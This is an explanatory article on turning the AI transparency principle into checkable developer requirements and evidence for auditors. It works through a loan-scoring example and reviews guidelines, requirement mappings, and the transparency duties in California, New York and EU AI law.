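# Turning Transparency from a Principle into Developer Requirements and Evidence for Evaluators

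## What do transparency, explainability and justified confidence mean?

Transparency is the principle in artificial intelligence (AI) ethics and governance that relevant information about an AI system, and about how its makers built it, should be available to the people who need it. Companies, governments and professional bodies began publishing such principles in large numbers after 2016, and legislators and standards bodies have since taken up transparency. Its usual wording doesn't specify what to build, write or test, so engineers, lawyers and auditors have looked for ways to turn it into duties a developer can carry out and evidence an outsider can examine.

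Suppose the board of a company that sells loan-scoring software to banks adopts a set of ethical principles, one of which promises "transparent AI". To act on that promise, an engineer at the company could publish the source code, describe the training data, draft a notice telling applicants that software scores them, or build a tool that gives reasons for each refusal. All of these count as transparency on some reading, and they cost very different amounts. Because nobody has written down what the promise requires, the engineer doesn't know which to do, and an auditor hired by one of the banks to examine the software can't tell whether the company has kept its promise.

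The company in this example is the developer, the organisation that builds the system (the European Union's AI Act calls this the "provider"). The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The auditor is an evaluator, anyone who judges a system on evidence, including internal reviewers, testing bodies and regulators. The loan applicants have none of these roles, although much of the information is ultimately for them.

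"Transparent AI" is a principle, a broad statement of what the company values that leaves open what to build. A requirement states what a named party must do or deliver, specifically enough for someone to check. For the loan software, one requirement might be that the developer's software gives the bank, with every refusal, the three inputs that lowered the applicant's score most, in plain words. An acceptance criterion is the observable condition under which the requirement counts as met. For this requirement, it could be that in a random sample of 200 refusals, every notice names three inputs, and improving any one of them while all other inputs stay the same raises the score. ForHumanity, an organisation that writes rules for AI audits, wants rules to be unambiguous and have a yes-or-no answer, according to *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), a report by the UK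 government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI).

Anything the company produces to meet the requirement is an artefact, including the notices, the code that writes them, the test script and the table of results. An artefact becomes evidence when someone uses it to support a claim about the system. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international vocabulary standard for this field, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property, with limits on the property's value, on the uncertainty, and on the period and conditions in which the statement applies. "Our AI is transparent" does not define a property clearly or set any of these limits. A usable claim would be that, with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 2 in 100 of the notices that version 4.2 issues this year will name an input that did not lower the score.

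### Four properties that people call transparency

The engineer's options differ in cost and in what they provide. Some give information about the system, and one gives reasons for a single result. ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies, admit in a technical specification on explainability that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency", and official texts do define its terms differently. Four terms are enough for most purposes. Transparency means that relevant information about a system and how it was made is available to those who need it. Explainability is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for a system's outputs. Interpretability is the property of a model that lets a person who reads it follow how it gets from input to output. Traceability is the ability to follow a result back to the data, decisions and versions that produced it.

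A system can have any one of these properties largely without the others. Suppose the company is transparent about a large neural network and publishes a long, honest account of where the training data came from, how often the network errs and for which borrowers it works badly. There may still be no way to read the network's millions of numerical weights as rules, no tool that produces reasons for a refusal, and no record of which version scored which applicant.

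Now suppose instead that the company scores applicants with a one-page points table, adding points for a steady income and subtracting them for a missed payment. The model is interpretable, because any analyst who saw the page could work out a score by hand. But the company publishes nothing, gives no reasons when it refuses an applicant, and has no record of whose judgement or what data determined the points. ISO/IEC call a system a "closed box" if people can obtain only its outputs, and an "opaque box" if it lacks intrinsic interpretability. The secret points table is therefore a closed box but not an opaque one, while a neural network whose weights anyone can download is only opaque. The older phrase "black box" covers both, which is unfortunate because disclosure opens a closed box but does little to make an opaque one interpretable.

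A bank has explainability alone if it buys a secret neural network with an add-on that writes a reason for each refusal, such as high debt relative to income. The applicant can understand the reason and perhaps act on it, but she learns nothing about the training data or the error rate, and nobody can trace the result. The separation is not perfect, because giving a reason discloses a little about the system. A bank has traceability alone if it uses an opaque network and keeps an archive of every input, model version and sign-off that outsiders never see. It can reconstruct a refusal, down to the exact model file and training set, but still has no reason to give the applicant.

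None of the four properties makes a system good. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its risk framework, that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, although it is hard to find out whether an opaque one is. Some writers define transparency more broadly. *Transparency and Explainability*, a teaching text from The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, also requires transparent AI to be justifiable, meaning that its makers can show that both the design process and the outcome are safe and fair. This definition makes transparency cover most of the other principles, which is a problem because a company that published proof of bias in its own software would not count as transparent. For an auditor, it seems more useful to use the narrower sense and say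 that the company was transparent about an unfair system.

The Alan Turing Institute also separates explanations of process from explanations of outcome. Describing how the company chose and checked its training data explains a process, while saying why one applicant was refused explains an outcome. The distinction is worth keeping because an engineer can deliver one kind of explanation without delivering the other.

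### What the guidelines ask for

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in their survey *Artificial Intelligence*, coded the principles in 84 published ethics guidelines from companies, governments, international bodies and non-profit organisations. No principle appeared in all of them. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness (68), the avoidance of harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The count for transparency probably overstates the agreement, because Jobin and colleagues included explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure under that heading. Two documents could therefore both count towards the 73 without making any of the same demands.

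The guidelines varied greatly on what organisations should disclose. Some issuers wanted them to reveal that they were using AI. Others wanted them to disclose source code, the use of data, the evidence for using AI, the system's limitations, the relevant laws, the people responsible, the investments behind the system or its possible impact. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits as a remedy, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector, perhaps because an audit gives outsiders access and a technical solution need not.

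Jobin and colleagues concluded that the guidelines lacked a "full correspondence between principles and actionable requirements". They also relayed an argument that transparency is a "proethical" condition, one that helps or hinders other principles, rather than an ethical principle in itself. This may help to explain why so many organisations could endorse it. A regulator may want information to find discrimination, while a company may offer it to win customers, and the two aims call for different information. The survey is limited because issuers in the United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents, and because it covered what organisations wrote but not what they did afterwards.

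The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries, was more specific. It adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019 and revised the text in May 2024. Under the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), organisations and individuals that play an active role in an AI system's life should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", and consistent with the state of the art. The information has four purposes:

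- to give people a general understanding of AI systems, including their capabilities and limitations;
- to make people aware that they are interacting with an AI system, including at work;
- "where feasible and useful", to let the people whom an output affects understand it, through plain information on the data, factors or logic behind it;
- to let people whom an output harms challenge it.

This is more useful to the engineer than a general call for transparency, because each purpose implies a reader. A duty to make applicants aware of the software suggests a notice on the bank's website, while an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs information about her own case. But the text is still a principle that doesn't specify how complete the information must be, and someone has to decide what is feasible and useful. It is also not legally binding, since an OECD recommendation carries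 only a political commitment.

In its commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, the OECD acknowledges that the term "carries multiple meanings" and says that transparency does not in general extend to source code or proprietary datasets. Some of the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues collected called for source code, so an engineer who consulted both would find conflicting instructions. The OECD also warns that requiring explainability can lead developers to use simpler and less accurate models, can harm privacy or security, and can burden small firms most. Traceability falls under the principle of accountability, where the OECD moved it in the 2024 revision. Its purpose there is to enable analysis of a system's outputs and responses to inquiries, so an auditor who read only the paragraph on transparency would miss the records he most needs.

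### From trust to justified confidence

Developers disclose information partly so that other people can decide how far to rely on a system. Many organisations describe this aim as trust, which was listed as a separate principle in 28 of the 84 documents surveyed by Jobin and colleagues. Trust alone is a poor target because it may reduce scrutiny, an objection found in a smaller number of the guidelines, and because a persuasive brochure can produce it as easily as a sound test can.

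CDEI distinguishes trust, which is whether someone trusts a thing, from trustworthiness, which is whether the thing deserves that trust. A bank that trusts unsound loan software takes on risks, while a bank that mistrusts sound software loses the use of a good tool. When trust and trustworthiness coincide, CDEI calls this "justified trust". Taken literally, this definition includes lucky guesses, such as a bank buying sound software after reading only the brochure. CDEI addresses this by setting organisations two problems to solve. They must evaluate the system reliably enough to have evidence (the information problem), and they must communicate that evidence at the right level of complexity to the people who rely on it (the communication problem).

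Confidence in a claim is justified when it is no stronger than the supporting evidence and reasoning allow. Justified confidence applies to a particular claim, not to "the AI" as a whole, and it comes in degrees.

Suppose all 200 refusal notices in the sample pass. If the true share of faulty notices were *p*, the chance of drawing a random sample with no faults would be (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1.5 per cent. The auditor can therefore say, at the customary 95 per cent level of confidence, that no more than about 1.5 per cent of notices are faulty. This result covers only the version he tested and the kind of applicant in his sample. Whether it is good enough depends on the use. A bank that refuses 1,000 people a day could still be sending out about 15 misleading notices daily. The general rule, according to ISO/IEC/IEEE, is that people need stronger grounds for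 confidence the more they depend on a system.

The idea of justified confidence comes from engineering. *Dependability and its Threats* (Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, 2004) defined dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". An ISO/IEC/IEEE standard defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US government, brought the phrase into AI policy in its 2021 final report, in the chapter *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. In a footnote, NSCAI credits the term to the 2019 edition of the standard, which ISO/IEC/IEEE replaced in December 2025. NSCAI treated justified confidence as a judgement about risk, in which the people in charge must decide how much confidence in the machine is enough in the circumstances.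 It also thought that the established ways of testing older systems could not provide that confidence for AI.

CDEI published its explanation of justified trust in December of the same year and took its model from accounting. British and American writers still use the vocabulary. In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust*, an article for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Pratt pairs "justified trust" with "calibrated trust", a realistic understanding of what AI can and cannot do.

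AI assurance provides grounds for confidence by measuring and evaluating a system, or the organisation behind it, against agreed criteria and communicating the result to those who have to decide whether to rely on it. In the accounting model that CDEI borrows, one party is responsible for the subject matter, a practitioner examines it, and a user relies on the conclusion. In the loan example, these are the company, the auditor and the bank. The practitioner needs suitable criteria, and evidence that is both sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable). A thousand pages on the company's ethics training would be irrelevant to a claim about refusal notices. Where the reasoning from evidence to claim is long, developers can set it out in a structured argument called an assurance case.

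If the company has never settled on a requirement, the auditor has no criteria and cannot do this work. The engineer cannot produce the right artefacts until she knows which claims they must support. NSCAI heard both complaints in national security. Agencies and oversight bodies found it hard to see into their systems, while vendors wanted clarity about the monitoring and auditability the government required. Turning transparency into practice therefore means telling developers what to deliver and evaluators what to ask for.

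## How is a principle broken down into requirements that can be checked?

Engineers who design physical products had to turn values into specifications long before companies published AI principles. In 2013 Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, proposed a tool for this step called the values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Van de Poel (2024) explains in *Design for values* that a value is the most general description of what is desirable, and a norm states what respecting that value means in a particular setting. A design requirement makes the norm specific enough to guide an engineer.

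A designer turns a broad value into a definite requirement by adding detail about the setting. Anyone can trace a requirement back to the value behind it by asking what purpose the designer meant it to serve. This also works for old designs whose makers never wrote their values down.

Van de Poel's main example is housing for laying hens. Designers of battery cages first aimed for economic efficiency, with requirements for egg production and feed. When animal welfare became a public concern, it had to be defined for caged hens. Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural surroundings, identified a set of needs that became norms: a hen should have enough living space, a nest to lay in, somewhere to scratch and bathe in dust, and a perch. Governments then turned the norms into numbers. For living space, the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to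 Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of a lecture by van de Poel, gives at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65 per cent of the area, both of which an inspector can check with a tape measure.

But nobody can deduce 450 cm², less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, from the words "animal welfare". Each step from principle to requirement takes expert knowledge and a judgement about how much is enough, and other people have judged differently. The European Union (EU) has since banned battery cages. The campaign group Compassion in Food Business gives 750 cm² per hen for the "enriched" cages that remain legal, while organic rules allow six hens per square metre, or about 1,670 cm² each, plus access to the outdoors. *Intentions and Values in Animal Welfare Legislation and Standards* (Lundmark, Berg and colleagues, 2014) examined 14 laws and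 private standards in four countries and found that food safety, meat quality and economic concerns had shaped the rules, as well as animal welfare.

Before specifying a value, a designer has to decide what it means, a step that van de Poel calls conceptualisation. In his example of a health app, if privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it early. If privacy means control, the app needs screens where users decide who sees what, and a database that records their decisions. If it means that data should go only where people find it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not to an employer, the designers must build those rules in from the start. The Delft institute argues that this step deserves its own level in the diagram. That seems right for transparency, because a company that hasn't chosen between disclosure and explanation will write requirements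 for both or for neither.

### From AI principles to lists of requirements

The best-known early attempt to turn AI principles into requirements came from the High-Level Expert Group that advised the European Commission. In 2019 the group derived seven requirements, including transparency, from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability). In 2020 it added a checklist for developers, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI).

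Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) borrowed the group's approach for *From What to How*, a review of 425 sources on how to build ethical machine learning. They sorted the available tools into a grid of five principles and seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring. To do this, they first had to translate the principles into requirements. Explicability became traceability, explainability and interpretability. Traceability meant documenting the datasets and processes behind a decision, and explainability meant being able to explain both the technical process and the human decisions around it. Interpretability was listed without a description.

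The grid filled unevenly, and developers who wanted to explain a finished model during testing had the most tools to choose from, perhaps because that problem looks solvable with mathematics. Morley and colleagues doubted that these mostly statistical tools gave people meaningful explanations, and they warned against treating the grid as a checklist. Their requirements are also still too broad for an auditor to establish that a company has failed to meet them. An auditor who finds one paragraph on training data in a manual can't say whether the company has achieved "traceability", because the list doesn't specify how much detail is needed.

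Prégent and Grinbaum still use the EU list, ALTAI, to train engineers, ethics reviewers and policymakers. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes their four-step exercise, in which participants find the ethical issues in a case, match each one to an ALTAI requirement, choose up to eight technical or organisational measures, and look for conflicts between the measures. In pilot sessions, participants readily raised concerns but struggled to turn them into measures, so Prégent and Grinbaum made the matching step compulsory.

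### A sentence template for explanations

One way to narrow the gap is to have people write requirements by filling in the blanks of a template. *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems* (Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues, 2022) presents such a template, derived from the ethics guidelines that 16 organisations had published in Finland. Nine were professional services or software firms, five sold to consumers and two were public bodies. Two researchers separately coded the passages on transparency word by word and settled their differences. Fourteen organisations had a transparency guideline, and 13 of those treated explainability as part of it.

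For their coding scheme they used an earlier definition from software engineering. Under that definition, a system is explainable if some explainer, by giving information, enables a particular addressee to understand a particular aspect of the system in a particular context. This gives four components:

- To whom? The guidelines mostly named customers and users, and sometimes developers, employees or partners.
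- About what? They listed the system's purpose, the role of AI in it, its inputs, behaviour, data, outputs and limitations.
- In which context? Someone might need the explanation while using, building, testing or auditing the system.
- By whom? Only two organisations addressed this. One wanted AI that explains itself, and the other wanted separate explanation tools.

The template combines the components into one sentence, modelled on the "user stories" that many software teams use to write requirements. For the loan software in the previous section, it might read: "As a refused applicant, I want to get an explanation of the main reasons for my score from the bank's letter, when I am deciding whether to contest the refusal." This is much better than asking for "transparent AI", because a blank in the template shows that nobody has made a decision. For instance, an engineer who tries to fill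 in the explainer will find that the bank and the developer have never agreed who writes the letter.

The template also leaves out two things. The definition requires the addressee to understand, while the template only requires that she get an explanation, so a letter full of jargon would satisfy it. Balasubramaniam and colleagues also dropped the "so that" clause that states the benefit at the end of an ordinary user story, which removed the link between the requirement and its purpose. Developers who use the template can easily restore the clause ("so that I can correct wrong data about me"), and probably should. The study doesn't show how well the template works, since it covered what organisations wrote, and the researchers had not yet tried the template in a real project.

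### The LIST and RISE mapping

A user story shows an engineer what someone wants, but an evaluator also needs to know what to inspect. In December 2025, researchers at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) and the Research Institutes of Sweden (RISE) published a mapping for that purpose. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) starts with the duties that the Act places on high-risk systems, which are scattered across many articles, and breaks them down into activities that an assessor can carry out.

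The researchers first sort the duties under eleven high-level requirements. Seven come from the expert group and serve here only as headings for legal duties. The other four cover quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping, which the expert group's list only partly captured. The researchers then divide the eleven into 48 sub-requirements. Some repeat the law, and others are the researchers' own reading of what someone would have to check.

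The next step, grounding, is to find an authoritative source for each sub-requirement that describes how organisations already meet it, such as an ISO/IEC standard, the audit manual of the professional body ISACA, or EU data protection law. Where those sources don't cover technique, the mapping draws on well-cited research. Grounding makes the mapping less arbitrary because a developer who disputes an activity can look up where it came from, but it doesn't prove that the activity is enough to satisfy the law.

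Finally, they attach 66 verification activities and give each one two labels. The first marks the activity as either a control, which checks procedures, documents and safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. The second shows whether the activity examines the data, model, process or final product. The result for transparency follows.

| Sub-requirement | Activity | Type | Target |
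|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Check for understandable explanations of single outputs | Test | Data, model, product |
| Explainability | Check that visual maps highlight the relevant parts of an input | Test | Data, model, product |
| Model and data traceability | Check for model cards (short documents on a model's use, performance and limits) | Control | Model, process |
| Model and data traceability | Check for datasheets on the origin and make-up of datasets | Control | Data, process |
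| Disclosure of AI use | Check that users know they are dealing with AI | Control | Product |
| Disclosure of AI use | Check that limitations and assumptions appear in disclaimers | Control | Product |
| Disclosure of AI use | Check that the system communicates known risks | Control | Product |
| Interpretability for end users | Check that plain language explains technical terms | Control | Product |

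Unlike the word "explicability", this table is specific enough for an auditor to plan a week's work from, but it has gaps. Only two of its eight activities are tests (13 of 66 across the whole mapping), so an assessor would spend most of the time confirming that documents and procedures exist. The table classes plain language as a control, although the obvious way to find out whether readers understand a text is to test it on them. The traceability activities concern documents about the model and the data, while the logs needed to trace a particular result come under accountability and record-keeping. Most importantly, the activities have no pass marks. For "understandable explanations", the assessor must still decide how understandable they should be, to whom and in what share of cases.

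Buscemi and colleagues tried the mapping on a system under development at Scania, the Swedish vehicle manufacturer. The system monitors the network inside a connected vehicle and flags traffic that looks like a cyberattack. For explainability, the engineers use logical rules that a person can read and an attribution method, which estimates how much each input contributed to an alert. For traceability, every model comes with documentation on its training data, assumptions and risks, and a planned datasheet will record where the network data came from, which attacks it covers and how the engineers processed it. For disclosure, the engineers plan for future versions to show on a display when the detector is active.

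The case shows that the mapping can organise the work on a real product. It is weaker evidence that the product complies, because many of the entries are instructions ("provide a datasheet") or plans rather than results measured against a threshold. The Scania table also leaves out the sub-requirement on interpretability for end users. That may be reasonable where the readers are security engineers, but no reason is given, so an outsider can't tell whether the omission was deliberate.

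### One chain in full: the loan-refusal notice

The missing parts are easier to see in an example that goes step by step from principle to test. The one below continues with the loan-scoring company, and all its figures are illustrative.

| Link | Content for the loan-refusal notice |
|---|---|
| Principle | Transparency |
| Norm | A refused applicant should learn the main reasons for her own refusal, so that she can spot wrong data and contest the result |
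| Requirement | With every refusal, the software gives the bank the three inputs that lowered the score most, in plain words |
| Owner | The developer's head of scoring, for the choice and wording of the inputs; the bank's lending manager, for sending them unaltered |
| Artefact | The code that picks the inputs, the notices, the test script and the table of results |
| Acceptance criterion | In a random sample of 200 refusals, the three inputs on every notice are the three whose improvement would raise the score most |
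| Test that could fail it | Replace each input in turn with the value typical of accepted applicants, rescore, rank the gains and compare the top three with the notice |

The acceptance criterion is stricter than the one in the previous section, which required only that improving any of the three inputs would raise the score. One applicant's case shows why. Four of her inputs are worse than is typical of accepted applicants. Improving her debt relative to income would add 45 points to her score, lower card balances would add 30, a longer credit history 25 and a smaller loan 12. Her notice names debt, card balances and loan size. It passes the looser criterion, since improving any of the three would raise her score. But the company promised to name the three inputs that lowered the score most, and loan size comes fourth, so the notice should fail, as it does under the stricter criterion.

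Writing the test down also reveals choices that the requirement left unstated. The ranking depends on what counts as a typical value, so the company has to set that figure before testing begins. Changing one input at a time can miss two inputs that matter only in combination. The phrase "in plain words" still has no criterion, but the company could show the notices to 50 of the bank's customers and require that at least 45 can say which facts counted against the applicant.

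If the developer supplies three correct reasons but the bank's letter template has room for only one, each can blame the other unless someone has written down who is responsible for the letter. In the LIST and RISE mapping, the letter falls under two transparency activities, explaining single outputs and using plain language. The applicant's chance to contest the result falls under accountability, as a control on "redress systems". An assessor who used only the transparency table would therefore examine the letter but not check what happens when someone replies to it.

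### When one principle yields incompatible requirements

The loan chain looks orderly partly because it follows only one reading of transparency. Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that terms such as fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts", which reasonable people interpret in conflicting ways depending on their political and philosophical beliefs. Vague wording hides the conflict until someone has to build something. He concludes that wide agreement on a principle lends no support to the norms and requirements people derive from it, so each step in any such chain needs its own justification.

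The applicant's notice, for example, failed because it named loan size instead of credit history. If the company had started from the norm that a refused applicant should learn what she can change, that notice would have been better than one naming credit history. She can ask for a smaller loan tomorrow, but she can only lengthen her credit history by waiting. Both norms are sensible readings of transparency, but a notice with room for three inputs can't satisfy both.

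Published catalogues differ in the same way. The *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024), from the University of Bonn, starts from the four principles of autonomy, beneficence, no harm and accountability. Some of its differences from the LIST and RISE mapping affect only where a requirement is listed. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine is under human oversight in the Bonn catalogue and under transparency in the mapping, but a developer would do the same thing either way. Other differences change what a developer has to do. For example, the Bonn catalogue includes a requirement for open development, under which developers should encourage open-source contributions. A company that keeps its scoring software secret could pass all eight transparency activities in the mapping and still not meet that requirement.

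The breakdown also varies with the people who do it. In eleven pilot sessions of their training exercise, Prégent and Grinbaum saw participants with a legal background start with privacy and non-discrimination, while many AI researchers and engineers started with robustness and safety. Policymakers and people from civil society often started with non-discrimination and well-being. Some groups reached agreement after comparing their reasoning, but others did not. The trainers made these observations informally and measured nothing, but the observations suggest that a breakdown by one profession will have predictable gaps.

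Defenders of the method can accept all of this. Buscemi and colleagues expressly allow for other decompositions, and van de Poel never held that a value has only one correct specification. Defenders answer that the rationale should be recorded. The company could write that it chose to name the largest causes in the notice because the purpose is to expose wrong data, and that it rejected the alternative because an error in an applicant's credit history might then never appear on her notice. A consumer group that disagrees can then challenge that specific reasoning. The Delft Design for Values Institute reports van de Poel's suggestion that people use the hierarchy to find out whether they disagree about the meaning of the value, a norm, a requirement or a trade-off.

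Once the parties have located the conflict, they can sometimes remove it by specifying the values again, which van de Poel calls respecification. For example, the notice could list the three largest causes and add one thing the applicant can change, though this would make it longer. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) similarly recommend focusing less on agreeing on principles and more on the tensions that arise between them in practice.

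Recording the reasons for a choice doesn't make it fair. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the most powerful parties and neglect everyone else. Loan applicants, for example, don't usually attend meetings between a bank and its software supplier. The record should therefore also state whom the company consulted. Otherwise, readers of a well-argued document may not notice that nobody asked the applicants.

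### When every requirement passes and the purpose fails

A cage with 450 cm² of floor per hen meets the space requirement even if it has no nest and no perch. Mittelstadt also worries that AI developers will meet ethical requirements without serving the principles behind them, which could give false assurance that a system is ethical. He draws on research into professional codes of ethics, which people often follow in letter rather than spirit. In one study he cites, the Association for Computing Machinery's code had little effect on the everyday decisions of software professionals and students. A meta-analysis found that the mere existence of a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour.

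This evidence concerns codes for people, which are mostly short and general, so it doesn't show that a precise requirement with a test would fail too. But precision may create its own risk, because a team that knows the pass mark can aim for it and forget why it was set. In the loan case, the bank could pass every check in the chain, with all 200 notices correct and all 50 customers able to understand them, while its complaints desk ignores every correction that applicants send in.

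One remedy is for a reviewer to work upwards from the requirements before release, asking what each one is for and whether together they are enough. *Chapter 20 Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2023), an unsigned summary of van de Poel's original chapter, describes two such criteria: a norm must be an appropriate response to the value, and the set of norms must be sufficient. The loan chain fails on sufficiency. Its norm mentions contesting the result, but nothing below it obliges anyone to correct the data, so the bank needs a further requirement to investigate a reported error and rescore the application by a set date. Companies can build this review into their internal audits. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that auditors check a system against the company's declared principles before deployment and define risk as the failure to achieve them.

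Upward checks do not test whether a system should be built at all. After the Delft lecture, an audience member asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should be designing battery cages. Van de Poel agreed that the question was important and said that his approach did not cover it. Similarly, a reviewer can trace every line of a refusal notice to the principle of transparency without asking whether software should be deciding these loans.

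The other remedy is to test the outcome itself. Van de Poel recommends trying out prototypes to see whether the design realises the intended value, then monitoring the product in use, because people may respond to it in ways that defeat its purpose. For example, more efficient light bulbs saved less energy than expected because buyers installed more lamps. For the refusal notice, the bank could recruit 40 volunteers and plant one serious error in each of their test files, such as a repaid loan listed as unpaid. Each volunteer would receive a refusal and try to get the decision corrected. If only 10 of the 40 find the error and obtain a corrected decision, the notice has failed, even if it passed the other tests.

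Such a test costs more than running a script, and a poor result doesn't show whether the developer's wording or the bank's complaints desk was at fault, so the narrower tests are still needed to find the cause. The outcome test also needs a pass mark, which a team can learn to aim for like any other. But it is harder to pass without serving the norm's purpose, because it counts applicants who got an error corrected, which is what the norm was meant to achieve.

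None of these replies gives a company a reason to do the work. Mittelstadt observed that "ethics has a cost" and that firms may drop ethical considerations when they conflict with commercial incentives, while firms lose nothing by signing a code without enforceable obligations and can improve their reputation by doing so. In the meta-analysis he cites, codes changed behaviour only where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. He expected translating principles into practice to remain a competitive process unless regulation changed fundamentally, with a developer that pays for planted-error tests taking on an expense its rivals can avoid.

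## What do laws and technical standards already require?

Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to require this work, and developers that skip it may now face fines. The laws differ in how far they turn principles into testable requirements. The loosest require a company to publish its own rules, while others list the contents of a document field by field. Very few describe behaviour that a tester could observe and mark as pass or fail.

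### California and New York: companies publish their own rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon that kills more than 50 people. The statute lists topics the framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessment and cybersecurity, but each company decides what to write about them.

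Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. The larger companies must also summarize their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why.

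Some information goes only to the state. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the larger ones must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

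A large developer that violates its own published framework breaks California law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives an evaluator a binding text to compare with the company's conduct. But the company chose the thresholds in that text, and a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. Neither statute applies to the loan-scoring company from the earlier sections, because its model is far too small.

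### The AI Act: records, instructions and a technical file

The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed stand-alone uses, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. It did so mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

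A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from these duties until its developer significantly changes the design. The company could therefore sell version 4.2 to one bank in November 2027 and keep selling the unchanged version to other banks for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An auditor will have to establish when a version first went on sale before deciding which rules to apply.

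Three articles of the Act contain most of the transparency duties. Article 12, the least specific of the three, covers logs. In the European Commission's online text, it requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the developer's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring in use. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

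Every other developer chooses which fields to log. Loan software can hardly serve the three purposes without recording the model version, inputs and score for each applicant, but the article doesn't name any of these fields. An auditor who found only times and error messages in a log would have to argue that it doesn't serve the purposes. Other articles require developers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, so the logs may already be deleted when an applicant complains a year later.

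Article 13 is more specific. It begins with a norm, that a system must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and then lists what the instructions for use must contain. For the loan software, the main items would be:

- the developer's contact details and the intended purpose;
- the level of accuracy the bank can expect, the metrics behind it, and circumstances that could change it;
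- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse;
- the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output;
- its performance for particular groups of people;
- the measures for human oversight, the maintenance it needs, and how to collect and read the logs.

A bank's auditor can check these items one by one, but four of the seven on capabilities and limitations apply only "where applicable" or "when appropriate", including those on explaining outputs and on performance for particular groups. The developer is the first to judge whether an item applies, and one whose software can't explain its scores might conclude that the item on explanation doesn't. The opening requirement counts against that reading, because a bank that can't interpret a score has not received a sufficiently transparent system.

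The technical documentation has the longest list of required contents. Under Article 11, the developer must draw it up before the system goes on sale, keep it up to date and use it to demonstrate compliance. Annex IV divides the contents into nine groups: a general description; the system's elements and development; its monitoring, functioning and control; the suitability of the performance metrics; risk management; changes over the system's life; the standards applied; the declaration of conformity; and monitoring after sale. For example, the file must include test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and it must describe where the training data came from and how it was selected, labelled or cleaned.

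The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized firms, and now also somewhat larger "small mid-caps", give this information on a simplified form, which the Commission must design. Outside testing bodies must accept the form, so evaluators may receive much less detail from smaller developers than from larger ones, even when the systems carry the same risk.

The file is for national authorities and notified bodies, the testing organisations that governments authorise to assess products. Biometric systems are the only listed stand-alone use that currently involves a notified body, as the Parliament and Council confirm in a recital. The loan company will therefore assess its own system, and perhaps nobody outside the company will read the file unless an authority asks for it. Article 11 gives the bank no right to see it.

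The applicant has two rights against the bank. The bank must tell her that it is using a high-risk system, and under Article 86 she can in certain circumstances obtain an explanation of the system's role in the decision. Separate disclosure duties in Article 50 already apply. According to the European Commission, developers have had to design systems so that people know when they are interacting with AI, and add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, since 2 August 2026. Developers of generators already on sale by that date had until 2 December to add the marks. These duties are among the easiest in the Act to test, since a tester can open a chatbot and look for the notice.

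### General-purpose models: a form with named readers

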